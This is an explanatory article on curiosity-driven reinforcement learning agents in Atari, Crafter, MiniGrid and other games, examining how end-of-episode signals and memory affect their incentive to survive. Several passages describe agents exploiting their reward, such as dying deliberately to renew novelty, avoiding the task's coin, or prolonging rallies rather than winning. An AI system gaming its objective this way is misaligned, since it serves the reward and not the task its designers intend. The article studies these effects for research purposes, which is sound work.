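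The worked example roughly shows how much risk such play could justify. Suppose the agent earns 1.5 per step near the skull and 1 per step elsewhere, and a death loses it 35.5 in reward. Staying near the skull is then better as long as the skull kills the agent less than about once every 70 steps. With the end-of-episode signal, the limit would be about once every 200 steps. A curious agent that is attracted to danger is less careful, but if the reward comes from near misses, it still has to survive most of them.

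### When failure is the interesting part

In other environments, failing can be the easiest way to see something new. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) compared RND and the curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues with an opposite kind of reward, which is high when the current state resembles those the agent has already seen in the episode. None of these agents received the task's reward.

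In Tetris, both novelty-seeking agents built more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell as training went on. They also got worse over time at Take Cover, a ViZDoom task about dodging fireballs. Simulated humanoid robots that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to jump off it, and on a moving treadmill they rolled around, "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls". The agent that sought familiar states learned to play Tetris without dying and to brace itself at the cliff edge.

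Berseth and colleagues attribute the difference to how much happens in each game without any skill from the agent. They used entropy to measure the variety of states each agent saw. Compared with random play, RND raised entropy by 30.8 in the Atari game Gravitar and by 20.4 in Carnival, but by only 1.5 in Tetris, and it lowered entropy by 1.2 in Take Cover. An agent has to act purposefully to see much that is new in Gravitar, but in Tetris the blocks keep arriving and careless play produces about as much variety as any other play, so a curious agent gains little by playing well.

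These experiments vary the kind of reward but not the restart point, so they can't show how much a dull restart discouraged the falls. They are still good evidence against any general claim that curiosity teaches agents to survive.

### A new level after every death

If each game over led to a new level that gave a reward of 2 per step for 50 steps, dying in the worked example would yield a return of about 139.5, compared with 100 for carrying on. If the agent could always die quickly and reach another new level as soon as the current one grew dull, it could receive 2 per step indefinitely, for a return of 200.

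The example assumes that new levels stay surprising, but some evidence suggests they may not. In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) trained agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, on mazes whose layout changed every episode. The rewards from visit counts, RND and the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues all fell to very low values early in training. In one randomly generated maze, the trained curiosity agent earned on average 0.0055 for opening a door, 0.0052 for turning and 0.0056 for moving forward, so a door into an unseen room was no more surprising than a step along a corridor. The forward model had apparently learned what the mazes have in common. If so, a new layout would give the agent little reason to die.

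Other methods are designed to treat the start of each episode as new. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the bonus depends only on what the agent has seen since the episode began. In the simplest case it equals $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the current state during the episode. An agent that has crossed every nearby square ten times earns about 0.1 per step there, and a reset restores the bonus to 1 even if the level is exactly the same. If returns also continued across resets, dying would be an easy way to renew the bonus.

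Henaff and colleagues also tried a version that remembered everything the agent had seen in its lifetime. It did significantly worse on 16 tasks in MiniHack, which is based on the dungeon game NetHack and builds a different dungeon for each episode. Those agents also received the task's reward, so the result concerns success at the tasks, not survival. But it suggests that lifelong memory, which deters dying in Breakout by making the opening dull, can make exploration less effective when the dungeon changes every episode.

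### Do curious agents die early in such games?

No published study appears to report how long agents trained on curiosity alone survive in NetHack, MiniHack, MiniGrid or Crafter. Researchers have trained such agents in several games of this kind but measured other things.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained agents without any task reward and measured how far they explored in 200 steps. In a maze that never changed, the visit-count and RND agents reached the ninth of ten rooms, and the curiosity agent reached the sixth. When the maze changed every episode, the visit-count agent reached only the fourth room, the RND agent the third and the curiosity agent the second. Changing the layout clearly hurt exploration, but nothing in these mazes can kill the agent. MiniHack does have lava and monsters, but Henaff and colleagues report task performance, not deaths.

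Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, would be a better test. The player has to find food and water, fend off attackers and build tools, and a player who dies starts again in a new random world with an empty inventory. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced the game, tests two kinds of agent trained without reward for a million steps. Plan2Explore, which seeks out situations where its learned model of the game makes uncertain predictions, scored 2.1%, compared with 2.0% for RND and 1.6% for random play.

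The Plan2Explore agent used a non-episodic value function, so it could collect more novelty after each death. A curious agent in this setting might stop avoiding death. But the score depends on which achievements the agent unlocks, such as collecting coal or making a stone sword, and many achievements take several steps within one life. A low score could therefore come from early deaths or from failure to learn the game.

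Later studies have the same gap. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* judged its Crafter agents by their achievements and how much of the map they covered. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) also counted achievements when it compared a new reward-free method with RND and two other novelty methods in Craftax-Classic, a closely related survival game. One human player in the Crafter study said they should "figure out what happens when i die", which at least shows that a person can be curious about dying.

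A simple, direct test would compare how long reward-free agents live in Crafter under two kinds of reset. An experimenter could train them without the end-of-episode signal, restoring the same world after every death in half of the runs and building a new one in the other half.

### A forgotten opening

In the worked example, the opening stays familiar permanently, but a neural network can lose what it has learned when it trains on something else, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* that this can make prediction-based rewards rise again in places the agent has already visited. Surviving longer could cause this forgetting, because the agent then collects a smaller share of its experience in the opening. If forgetting raised the opening's reward from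 0.1 to 0.5 per step, the reward lost by dying and replaying 50 steps would fall from 35.5 to 19.7.

Hwang and colleagues studied forgetting in grid worlds and proposed a remedy. Their agent divides the environment into fragments at moments of high surprise and trains a separate predictor for each one. When it returns to a fragment, it retrieves that fragment's predictor. The agent forgot less and performed better in Atari games with varied surroundings, which suggests that forgetting had hurt performance in those games.

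How much a model forgets depends on whether it keeps training on old experience. In one test from *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), a new object appeared in the environment after 500,000 steps and disappeared after 1.5 million. Plan2Explore agents stored past experience in a large buffer, and their models showed no sign of forgetting the object after it disappeared. When the experimenters instead emptied the buffer as the object disappeared, the model's error rose sharply.

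The agents in the 2018 large-scale study were closer to the second case, since PPO normally discards each batch of experience after training on it. But they constantly returned to the opening, and with 128 copies of the game running in parallel, at least one copy was often there. Forgetting is therefore a bigger risk for parts of the game the agent rarely visits than for the opening, unless the agent gets so good at surviving that it rarely restarts.

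The most detailed recent evidence on false novelty comes from *Remember to be Curious* (May 2026). Its agent, a simulated drone, explores photorealistic scans of buildings. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or pause. During training, a second program builds a three-dimensional reconstruction of the building from everything the drone has seen so far in the episode, and uses it to predict the next view. The drone receives a reward of 0.5 if the prediction is clearly wrong and almost nothing if it is roughly right.

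After training on curiosity alone, the agent saw 74.9% of the surfaces in unfamiliar buildings within 1,024 steps. The best rival, which also had a depth sensor, saw 74.6%. The lead was larger after 256 steps, at 56.5% against 52.7%. The experimenters then changed how much the predictor and the agent could remember.

- With the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues, which has no lasting record of the building, agents collapsed into spinning on the spot or got stuck against obstacles.
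- With a reconstruction built from only the last 64 frames, agents roamed around locally and did not venture far.
- With the full reconstruction but a short memory in the agent itself, exploration was worse than with a long memory, because the agent needs to know where it has been in order to find somewhere new.

The 64-frame result fits how the drone moves. A full turn on the spot takes 24 steps, so the predictor's memory still holds the views from the start of the turn when the drone finishes it. On a circuit longer than 64 steps, the first views have dropped out of memory by the time the drone returns to them, so it can collect the same rewards repeatedly without leaving the area.

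Nothing in these buildings kills the drone, and every episode lasts 1,024 steps, so the study doesn't test whether forgetting makes agents die. It does suggest that forgetting could affect survival in two opposite ways. If the model forgets the area where episodes start, the agent loses less novelty by dying and returning there. But if the model also keeps forgetting the agent's current surroundings, the agent can find novelty without dying. Which effect is stronger depends on which place the model forgets faster.

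### When death is final

An absorbing state soon yields almost no curiosity reward, so it would deter a curious agent more than a reset does if the agent somehow knew about the state beforehand.

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, give a theory, first posted in 2022, in which finality does all the work. Their agents try to keep as many future paths open as possible. The value of a state $s_0$ is

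$$V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

The first entropy, $H(A \mid s_t)$, is high when the agent varies its actions, and the second is high when an action can lead to many next states. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. A dead agent has only one possible action and one possible next state, so both entropies stay at zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that this gives the agent an implicit "survival instinct". An end-of-episode signal creates a survival incentive in the same way, because values are positive before death and zero afterwards.

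A test of this idea used a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner. The agent lost one unit of energy per step and could move only while it had some left. With plenty of energy, it wandered through all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went towards food with little or no variation. A random walker died before it had seen much of the grid, while an agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source.

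A reset would affect this agent differently from a curious one. Suppose it has nine equally useful moves at every step and $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$. Each step is worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ living forever is worth about 220. Permanent death is worth 0. If death instead returned the agent to an opening with the same nine moves, that opening would also be worth 220, so the agent would lose nothing by dying. Repeated visits wouldn't make the opening less valuable because, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explain, the agent's interest in a state doesn't depend on what it has experienced before.

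Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that artificial agents for the physical world should face this kind of permanent death. They call an agent *mortal* if its environment has states where it can't continue and no outside reset rescues it. They contrast this with ordinary training, where an ending just returns the agent to the start and may mean success or failure. They also treat finality as a matter of degree. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to undo, smashing the jar is much harder to undo, and death is the limiting case.

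The agents they propose would seek *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future. Empowerment is zero in a terminal state because every action there has the same result. This gives a mortal agent a reason to avoid death, and the reason does not fade with familiarity. But they only argue for this and report no experiment showing that such agents learn to survive.

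Learning is the harder problem, because an agent that can die only once can't learn from repeated deaths. The Breakout agent gets little curiosity reward from the opening because it has died and restarted many times. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by calculating the best policy from known transition probabilities, so their agent can account for an absorbing state without ever having entered it.

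### Adding a separate fear signal

Another approach is to show the agent examples of danger in advance. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried this in Sidewalk, a 3D navigation task with a reward for reaching a goal. The agent can also die, which ends the episode without a penalty or other explanation. They trained a memory network on 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching the fatal area and 38 of harmless movement. As the agent learned the task, the network compared the agent's latest views with those sequences and gave a negative reward if the views looked too much like an approach to danger.

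The threshold sets how close the resemblance must be before the penalty applies. Episodes could last at most 150 steps.

| Agent | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| PPO with no fear signal | 115 |
| Fear signal, low threshold (0.25) | 129 |
| Fear signal, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 |
| Fear signal, high threshold (0.95) | 108 |
| Earlier fear signal based on single images | 61 |

The low and middle thresholds lengthened episodes, although results varied by roughly 10 steps either way over five runs. At the high threshold, the penalty applied only to very close matches, and episodes were slightly shorter than with no fear signal. The earlier method did worst because it gave a small penalty at every step, and dying quickly ended the penalties. This is a familiar effect of negative rewards when returns end with the episode.

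The agents that lived longer still had almost no success at the task. The average task reward was 0.001 or less for every agent in the table, while a method that started from a known good policy had reached 0.769. The base agent had no curiosity reward, so the experiment doesn't show how fear and curiosity would interact. The fear signal also gives the agent information about what counts as failure, as a learned penalty does.

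### When is boredom with the opening enough?

An agent can learn to fear a dull opening only if it can die many times and remember what follows. It also needs to value what happens after the reset, which means returns that continue across episodes. Given that, let $C$ be the cost of death from the earlier formula, $d$ the curiosity reward on the fatal step and $r_F$ the reward for an ordinary step at the frontier. The agent does better to stay alive when

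$$d - r_F < \gamma\, C$$

A surprising death raises the left side. The right side falls if the opening is new to the agent or the agent has forgotten it, or if the route back to the frontier is short. If the opening gives more intrinsic reward than the frontier, $C$ is negative and the agent gains even from an unremarkable death. For the reset to deter dying, the agent must also need to survive to reach the frontier. In Tetris, careless play keeps producing new patterns, so the agent gains very little by avoiding death.

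Breakout fits these conditions well. If the game instead built a differently shaped wall after each game over, a curious agent would have much less reason to save its last ball, at least until its forward model learned to predict the new walls too.

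## What changes when curious agents do see the end of an episode?

The RND paper contains the most direct test. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in Montezuma's Revenge. For some agents the intrinsic return stopped at game over, and for others it continued into the next game. The second group explored more of the game. A later method, BYOL-Explore, explored at least as widely with returns that stop at game over, so stopping them there doesn't always reduce exploration.

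### Exploring Montezuma's Revenge without the score

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms. The player needs keys to open locked doors. Points are rare, and most come from picking up objects and opening doors.

In the test, the agents earned the RND reward for unfamiliar screens and nothing for points. Losing a life did not count as an ending, so the two groups differed only in whether the return stopped at game over. Burda and colleagues ran each setting five times and tried the non-episodic return with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, which correspond to planning over roughly 100 and 1,000 steps.

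The researchers counted the rooms each agent found over a whole training run and recorded its average score per game. The score is a reasonable second measure because reaching many of the rooms requires taking keys and opening doors, both of which earn points.

The non-episodic agents did best on both measures. Those with a discount factor of 0.999 found more rooms than those with 0.99, and one of them found 21 of the 24. Four of the five runs at 0.999 reached a best score of 6,700. An average human player scores 4,753, but in a typical game rather than a best one. The agents' scores did not stay high, because an agent that isn't rewarded for points has no reason to keep picking up an object once the result is familiar.

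This is good evidence, since both groups used the same game, curiosity reward and learning algorithm, and Burda and colleagues had seen the same advantage in preliminary experiments. But it comes from one game and five runs per setting. Results in Montezuma's Revenge also vary a great deal between runs, because they depend heavily on a few early choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or the right. When Burda and colleagues repeated another of the paper's experiments with new random seeds, they found a large discrepancy in performance.

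### How much must a risky jump pay?

Burda and colleagues explain the advantage with the example of Alice, the player who risks a game over to reach a suspected secret room. The earlier worked example shows how much the signal should matter to her. Let $C$ be the cost of death, $p$ the chance that the jump is fatal, and $x$ the amount that success would add to the value of staying put. The jump is worth making when

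$$(1-p)\,x > p\,C, \quad\text{or}\quad x > \frac{p}{1-p}\,C$$

In that example, $C$ is 100 with the signal and 35.5 without it, and staying put is worth 100.

| Chance of death | Gain needed with the signal | Gain needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 100 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 900 | 320 |

When a jump carries a 50% chance of death, an agent that sees the end-of-episode signal should jump only if success would more than double what it already expects, while an agent that doesn't see it needs a gain of only about a third.

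A discount factor of 0.999 changes this comparison. Staying put is then worth 1,000, and an agent with the signal loses all of it by dying. Without the signal, death means a reset and a 50-step replay, which reduces that value by only about 44 because 50 dull steps matter little to an agent that plans over 1,000. At even odds, success must still double the expected return to justify the risk for an agent with the signal, while a gain of 4.4% is enough for an agent without it. This fits the higher room counts at 0.999. However, an agent with a longer horizon can also plan for more distant rewards, and Burda and colleagues do not report how often each kind of agent died. It is therefore unclear whether the agents reached more rooms because they took more risks.

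### When caution raises the score

In a game where staying alive is most of the task, the same caution can produce a high score. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with a different novelty reward, including a version that received no reward from the game. That version scored 383 in Breakout, more than ten times the human reference score, which they attribute to the agent learning to stay alive.

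The agent learned from stretches of play that never crossed the end of an episode, so it didn't learn what came after a reset. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that its scores confirm the 2018 large-scale study's finding that curiosity often aligns with a game's own objective. But in that study, Burda and colleagues had removed the end-of-episode signal to separate exploration from survival. The two can't be separated in the score of 383, because *Never Give Up* has no matching run with returns that continue past game over.

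The results in other games were mixed. Without the game's reward, the agent beat the human reference score in Q\*bert and Space Invaders but lost badly in Pong, scoring −8.4 on a scale from −21 to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored about 3,400, below the human score of 4,800.

A maze experiment in the same paper shows that an agent can learn to survive without exploring. In Random Disco Maze, stepping into a wall ends the episode, and the next one has a new layout. The walls also change colour at random at every step, so the screen always looks new. Agents trained with RND and no task reward learned not to walk into walls, which would have cut off their intrinsic reward, but they did not explore the maze. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that "staying alive is enough", because an agent can move back and forth between two squares and still see something new each time.

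The paper's own agent measured novelty in features that mostly ignore what it can't control. In the same maze, it followed each branch as far as it could before turning back. Episodes ended the same way for both kinds of agent, so the difference in exploration came from the reward. The end-of-episode signal gave both a reason to avoid walls, but this helped exploration only when the reward also favoured going somewhere new.

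### Adding the game's reward

In a second experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues also gave their agents the game's reward. The return from points stopped at game over in every run, while the intrinsic return stopped there in some runs and continued in others. Both returns used a discount factor of 0.99. They used both an ordinary policy network and a recurrent one, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

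With both networks, the agents with non-episodic intrinsic returns again found more rooms. The gap was smaller than in the runs without points, and average scores were similar. Burda and colleagues think the gap shrank because points preserve useful behaviour, such as taking keys, after curiosity about it has faded.

The design suggests a second reason. Every agent's return from points stopped at game over, so they all had something to lose by dying. If future points are worth 50 to an agent at the frontier and it expects to lose all of them at game over, the loss from dying in the worked example rises from 100 to 150 with the intrinsic signal, and from 35.5 to 85.5 without it. The loss with the signal was almost three times the loss without it and is now less than twice as large, so the two agents should behave more alike.

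The number of rooms found and the average score can also differ in how they rate an agent, because a room counts as found if the agent reaches it once in the whole training run, while the average score reflects what the agent does in a typical game. An agent that takes risks, reaches a distant room and then dies there increases the number of rooms found without raising its average score much.

### Why points still need an ending

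Even if game over is too harsh an ending for curiosity, ignoring it for points as well would reward the deliberate restarts mentioned earlier.

Suppose a key lies 50 steps from the start, the next reward is another 300 steps away, and each is worth 1 to the agent. With the key in hand, the agent can die at once and go back for another key, or it can fetch the second reward first. If returns continue past game over and the discount factor is 0.99, dying at once and repeating forever is worth

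$$\frac{0.99^{50}}{1-0.99^{50}} \approx 1.53$$

Fetching the second reward before starting the same loop is worth only about 0.12. If returns stop at game over, dying is worth 0 and fetching the second reward is worth about 0.05, so the agent carries on.

The agent therefore needs a return that stops for points and a return that continues for curiosity. Burda and colleagues use the fact that a return is a sum, so the agent can estimate its two parts separately. Their network has two outputs for value, known as *value heads*. In the one-step form used earlier, with $e$ for the extrinsic reward and $i$ for the intrinsic reward, the heads learn from these targets:

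$$y_E = e + \gamma_E\,(1-d)\,V_E(s')$$

$$y_I = i + \gamma_I\,V_I(s')$$

The end-of-episode signal $d$ appears only in the target for points. Suppose the opening is worth 1.5 in future points and 64.5 in future curiosity, and the last step earns no points. At game over, the target for points is then 0 and the target for curiosity is $i + 63.9$. The algorithm calculates separately how much better each action did than expected in points and in curiosity, then combines the two results to update the policy.

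The team also made the opposite mistake, through a bug that OpenAI says filled an array with zeros and so made the extrinsic returns non-episodic. If the array held the end-of-episode flags, this would be the same as setting $d$ to 0 in the target for points. The researchers noticed only because the value estimates for points looked "suspiciously periodic". That pattern makes sense if each estimate included the early rewards of the next game, which would recur after every reset. OpenAI does not report that the agent had learned to die on purpose, but it reports significant improvements every time the team fixed a bug.

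Separate value heads also allow separate discount factors. Raising the factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance in Montezuma's Revenge, but also raising the factor for curiosity to 0.999 hurt performance. Burda and colleagues note that this conflicts with their runs on curiosity alone, where the higher factor did no harm. They don't explain the conflict, so we can't conclude that 0.999 is better for curiosity in general.

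The benefit of two value heads is less clear when both returns stop at game over. In the RND paper, a single head did slightly better in that case. But in Procgen-Maze, a maze game with a reward for reaching the goal, Yuan and colleagues found that two value functions beat one trained on the sum of the rewards, both in a single fixed maze and when the maze changed every episode. With changing mazes, though, curious agents did little better than agents trained on the task's reward alone.

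### BYOL-Explore: more than 20 rooms with the signal

*BYOL-Explore*, a 2022 method that rewards prediction errors in learned features, is the main counterevidence. Its agents explored Montezuma's Revenge without the score and with intrinsic returns that stop at game over. They found more than 20 rooms on average over three runs, compared with 17 for the best published RND result, which used non-episodic returns. *BYOL-Explore* calls its own setting arguably harder, because non-episodic returns make an agent less risk-averse.

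The same study re-ran RND with episodic returns. This version found fewer rooms than the published one, as the risk argument predicts, but it matched the published result when the policy network was recurrent. A better network can apparently make up for any harm from the end-of-episode signal. But recurrence doesn't always help. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on Mario and a grid world, some curiosity methods did significantly worse with a recurrent policy. They suggest that a recurrent network supplies context from the current episode, while most curiosity rewards measure novelty over all of training.

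BYOL-Explore succeeded even though the worked example suggests it should have been extremely cautious. At the discount factor it used in Atari, 0.999, an agent in the example loses 1,000 in future reward by dying if it receives the end-of-episode signal, compared with 44 if it experiences death as a reset. But the example assumes that the frontier gives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely. A real agent that stays in one place soon finds it familiar, and then has much less to lose by taking a risk.

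BYOL-Explore's reward adjustment may strengthen this effect. By default, it subtracts a running average from the curiosity rewards and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns 0.1 per step on familiar ground, and a jump has a 5% chance of reaching something worth 100 but is otherwise fatal. Staying is worth 10 and jumping is worth 5, so an agent that sees the end-of-episode signal should stay. But if the adjustment turns the 0.1 into zero, staying is worth nothing and the agent should jump.

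No one has tested whether this explains the room count. In runs that also used the game's reward, the agent's best score in Montezuma's Revenge was 13,518 with the adjustment and 5,093 without it. The higher score fits this explanation, but the adjustment could have helped in other ways, for example by focusing learning on the least predictable parts of the game.

The table gives the results of the study's ten-game comparison without the score as a reward, using each agent's highest average during training.

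| Game | Human | BYOL-Explore | RND | Pathak and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 10,965 | 1,442 | 692 |
| Freeway | 30 | 13 | 10 | 16 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 796 | 955 | 1,040 |
| Hero | 30,826 | 22,079 | 16,964 | 2,567 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 5,147 | 2,306 | 3 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 1,499 | −84 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 5,496 | 4,309 | 469 |
| Q\*bert | 13,455 | 200,081 | 12,233 | 1,062 |
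| Solaris | 12,327 | 4,298 | 2,897 | 2,852 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 101 | 400 | 158 |

BYOL-Explore did best of the three methods in seven games and beat the human score in three. These tests include no non-episodic runs, so they can't show whether the signal raised or lowered any of the scores. The comparison with published RND can't show this either, because the two studies used different curiosity rewards, learning algorithms and networks, any of which could account for the three extra rooms. Still, the result shows that an agent can explore most of the level even when its returns stop at game over.

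### Two meanings of "episodic"

Researchers also call a bonus "episodic" if its memory resets each episode, like the one from Henaff and colleagues described earlier. Malegaonkar and colleagues contrast such bonuses with *global* ones, which compare a state with everything the agent has ever experienced. An agent's returns can stop or continue at game over with either kind of memory, and death has different consequences in each case.

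| | Returns stop at game over | Returns continue |
|---|---|---|
| Memory lasts for all of training | Death cuts off all future reward | Death leads to a replay of familiar ground |
| Memory starts afresh each episode | Death cuts off all future reward | Death makes familiar ground rewarding again |

RND's measure of novelty carries over between episodes, so it did not reset at game over even for the "episodic" agents in the 2018 comparison. The agent from *Never Give Up* combines this lasting measure with one that resets each episode. One part of its reward is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts similar states the agent has visited in the current episode, so this part is half as large at a count of four as at a count of one. The agent multiplies this part by a factor between 1 and 5 that depends on RND's measure.

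The kind of memory a curiosity bonus uses affects how long the incentive to survive lasts. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked a global and an episodic bonus during training. The global bonus started high and shrank considerably, while the episodic one stayed within a narrower range and was larger for most of training. If returns stop at game over, an agent with a global bonus should therefore have less to lose by dying as training goes on. An episodic bonus renews with each episode, so the agent keeps a reason to stay alive long enough to collect it.

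Memory that resets each episode is useful when the environment changes between episodes. Yuan and colleagues trained agents without the game's reward on Mario levels drawn at random for each episode, and the two rewards that worked best on their own both had an episodic component. This result doesn't show which way of handling returns at game over is better.

The memory can also carry over from one game to the next. In one experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues kept it for three consecutive games and supplied hand-made features such as the player's position and the number of keys. Repeating the first game's route earned less curiosity reward in the second and third, and the agent used the keys on different doors each time. Its average score rose from 14,660 in the first game to 34,040 in the third. Although the agent was also rewarded with points, the experiment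 shows that curiosity can link games through memory as well as through the return.

### What later agents do at game over

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the successor to Never Give Up, the first agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual Atari set. The agent extends the idea of two value heads by using separate networks for the values of intrinsic and extrinsic reward. These were separated because the two rewards can differ greatly in size and noisiness, and a single network had trouble learning both. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which later described the design, also says that the split stops the two learning signals from interfering with each other. Neither paper gives a different treatment of game over as the reason.

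In a small test in the Agent57 paper, an agent can collect a coin, which is the task, but doing so ends the episode. The most exploratory policy learned to avoid the coin, as the earlier argument about the vest in the VizDoom maze predicts. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that this wouldn't happen if the episode continued. Agent57 could tolerate this behaviour because it also trained policies driven mostly by the task's reward, and it chose among its policies according to their scores. An agent driven only by curiosity would have no reward-driven policy to choose.

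More recent agents often don't separate the two returns. In *Simulus*, Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. The model predicts the next observation, the task's reward and whether the episode will end. The agent gets an intrinsic reward where four versions of the model's predictor disagree, and adds it to the task's reward before estimating a single value. An ending that cuts off future task reward in that estimate must therefore cut off future intrinsic reward too.

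This simpler design still worked well. When Cohen and colleagues removed the intrinsic reward, performance clearly fell on a selection of Atari games and robot-control tasks. They did not test a version in which curiosity continues past the end of an episode. That version would need a second value estimate, and the model would also have to predict the start of the next episode.

Yuan and colleagues' library would suit a broader comparison, but the seven questions in their study do not include whether intrinsic returns should stop at game over. The 2018 runs on Montezuma's Revenge therefore remain the clearest direct evidence.

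## Do high scores show exploration, survival or the design of the games?

Counting the rooms an agent visits in Montezuma's Revenge measures exploration fairly directly, but for most Atari games researchers mainly report a curious agent's score. *BYOL-Explore* argues that the score measures exploration because an agent has to visit many parts of a game to earn a lot of points. That is reasonable for the ten games in that study, which are all hard to explore, but not for Pong, where a player can win 21–0 on a single screen.

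### What each explanation predicts

If curious agents score well because they explore, they should do best where points come from new places or situations, and badly where scoring means repeating something familiar. If they score well because they avoid a dull restart, their scores should rise with the length of their games, and they should have no advantage where a longer game earns nothing.

Burda and colleagues propose that game designers, whom they compare to architects, urban planners and gardeners, set up a curriculum that guides players through a game. An agent that looks for novelty then follows a path laid out for human players and collects points along the way. This explains why exploration raises scores, so it is compatible with the idea that the agents explore. But it also implies that the same agents would do worse in an environment that nobody had designed for players.

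The score may also depend on how the game displays scoring. If scoring sets off a flash that the forward model can't predict, the agent may pursue the flash and earn points as a by-product. In that case, covering the part of the screen where the flash appears should remove the skill.

Survival is the easiest of these explanations to check against existing results, because games end in different ways. The table shows what an agent would do if its only aim were to delay the restart.

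| Game | What ends it | Best way to put off the restart | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Losing the fifth ball | Keep returning the ball | Raises it |
| Atlantis | Losing the whole city | Shoot down the attackers | Raises it |
| Mario | Losing the last life | Wait somewhere safe until time runs out | Little progress |
| Pong | Either side reaching 21 points | Prolong each rally | None |
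| Bowling | Finishing ten frames | Delay the next ball | None |
| Ice Hockey | The clock | Nothing works | None |

### Pong and Bowling

The curious agent's games of Pong got longer, but its score didn't rise to match. OpenAI says the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win, even against the game's built-in opponent. The curriculum built into the game by its designers doesn't explain this, because they reward winning the point. Avoiding a dull restart doesn't explain it well either, so the simplest explanation is that the moving ball attracted the agent.

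To find out how much of the agent's behaviour came from playing against an opponent with a fixed strategy, Burda and colleagues had a curiosity-driven agent control both paddles. The two players shared the early layers of one network, which chose a pair of actions at each step. The score doesn't measure skill when one agent plays both sides, so the evidence of learning is the rallies, which eventually became so long that they broke the emulator. The agent therefore learned to return the ball without an opponent to copy or a score to follow, but winning at Pong also requires hitting the ball past an opponent.

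In Bowling, by contrast, survival can't explain the good score. The player can't die, and a strike finishes a frame with one ball instead of two, so good play ends the game sooner. Yet OpenAI reports that the curious agent played better than agents trained directly on the clipped score. It attributes this to the scoreboard, which flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict.

Reward clipping makes the comparison less impressive than it sounds. Researchers often limit each reward to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable, so a large jump in the score counts the same as a single point. An agent trained that way has little reason to prefer a strike to a few pins, while the flash gives the curious agent a reason to seek strikes. The curious agent may have won because the other agents were trained on rewards that poorly reflected the score.

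OpenAI's explanation, the flashing scoreboard, is tentative, and blanking out the scoreboard would test it. Designers add such effects to celebrate success, so the agent may have picked up a cue meant for human players. If the scoreboard had flashed after a gutter ball instead, the same curiosity reward might have taught the agent to miss.

### Atlantis and Ice Hockey

Burda and colleagues name Atlantis and Ice Hockey among the games where a curious agent can do worse than a random one. They suggest that the game's reward may have little to do with what the agent explores, or that the agent may explore inefficiently. They don't say which reason applies to which game.

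Ice Hockey fits the first reason. The game runs for a fixed time, so an agent gains nothing by surviving, and the score is the difference between the two teams' goals. An agent that chases the puck out of curiosity can let in goals without losing curiosity reward. Like the Pong agent, it may have learned something about the game that the score does not measure.

The survival explanation fits the Atlantis result less well. The player defends a city with fixed guns, and shooting down attackers prolongs the game and earns points. An agent with a strong aversion to restarting should have beaten random play, but the curious agent didn't. Perhaps the waves of attackers look so alike that the opening is no more predictable than the rest of the game, or perhaps the city's fall is more surprising than its defence. Either way, curious agents evidently don't learn to survive in every game where survival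 would raise their score.

### Breakout and Mario

A rising score in Breakout could be explained by exploration, survival or good design, because returning the ball keeps the game going, breaks up the wall and earns points all at once.

Recordings of trained agents might help by showing whether they slow down as the last bricks disappear. Clearing the wall brings up a new, full one, the same familiar sight that follows a game over. If an agent protects its last ball because a full wall earns it little curiosity reward, it should also avoid hitting the last brick. An agent that had only learned to stay alive would have no reason to do so. The difference should appear at least once clearing the wall is no longer a surprise, since OpenAI reports a spike in curiosity reward when the agent first cleared it, after several hours of training.

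Mario gives better evidence that survival alone doesn't explain the high scores. A player who stands in a safe spot can stay alive until the clock runs out, so an agent that only put off dying would have little reason to move on. But the curious agent went through level after level, which suggests that it was seeking new territory.

Mario's levels run in one direction and almost every new screen is also progress, so the game can't show whether the same drive would work without the designers' help. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) accept the score as a measure of curious agents in linear games such as Mario, but warn that it may fail where an environment allows many possible tasks.

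### Does novelty track the score?

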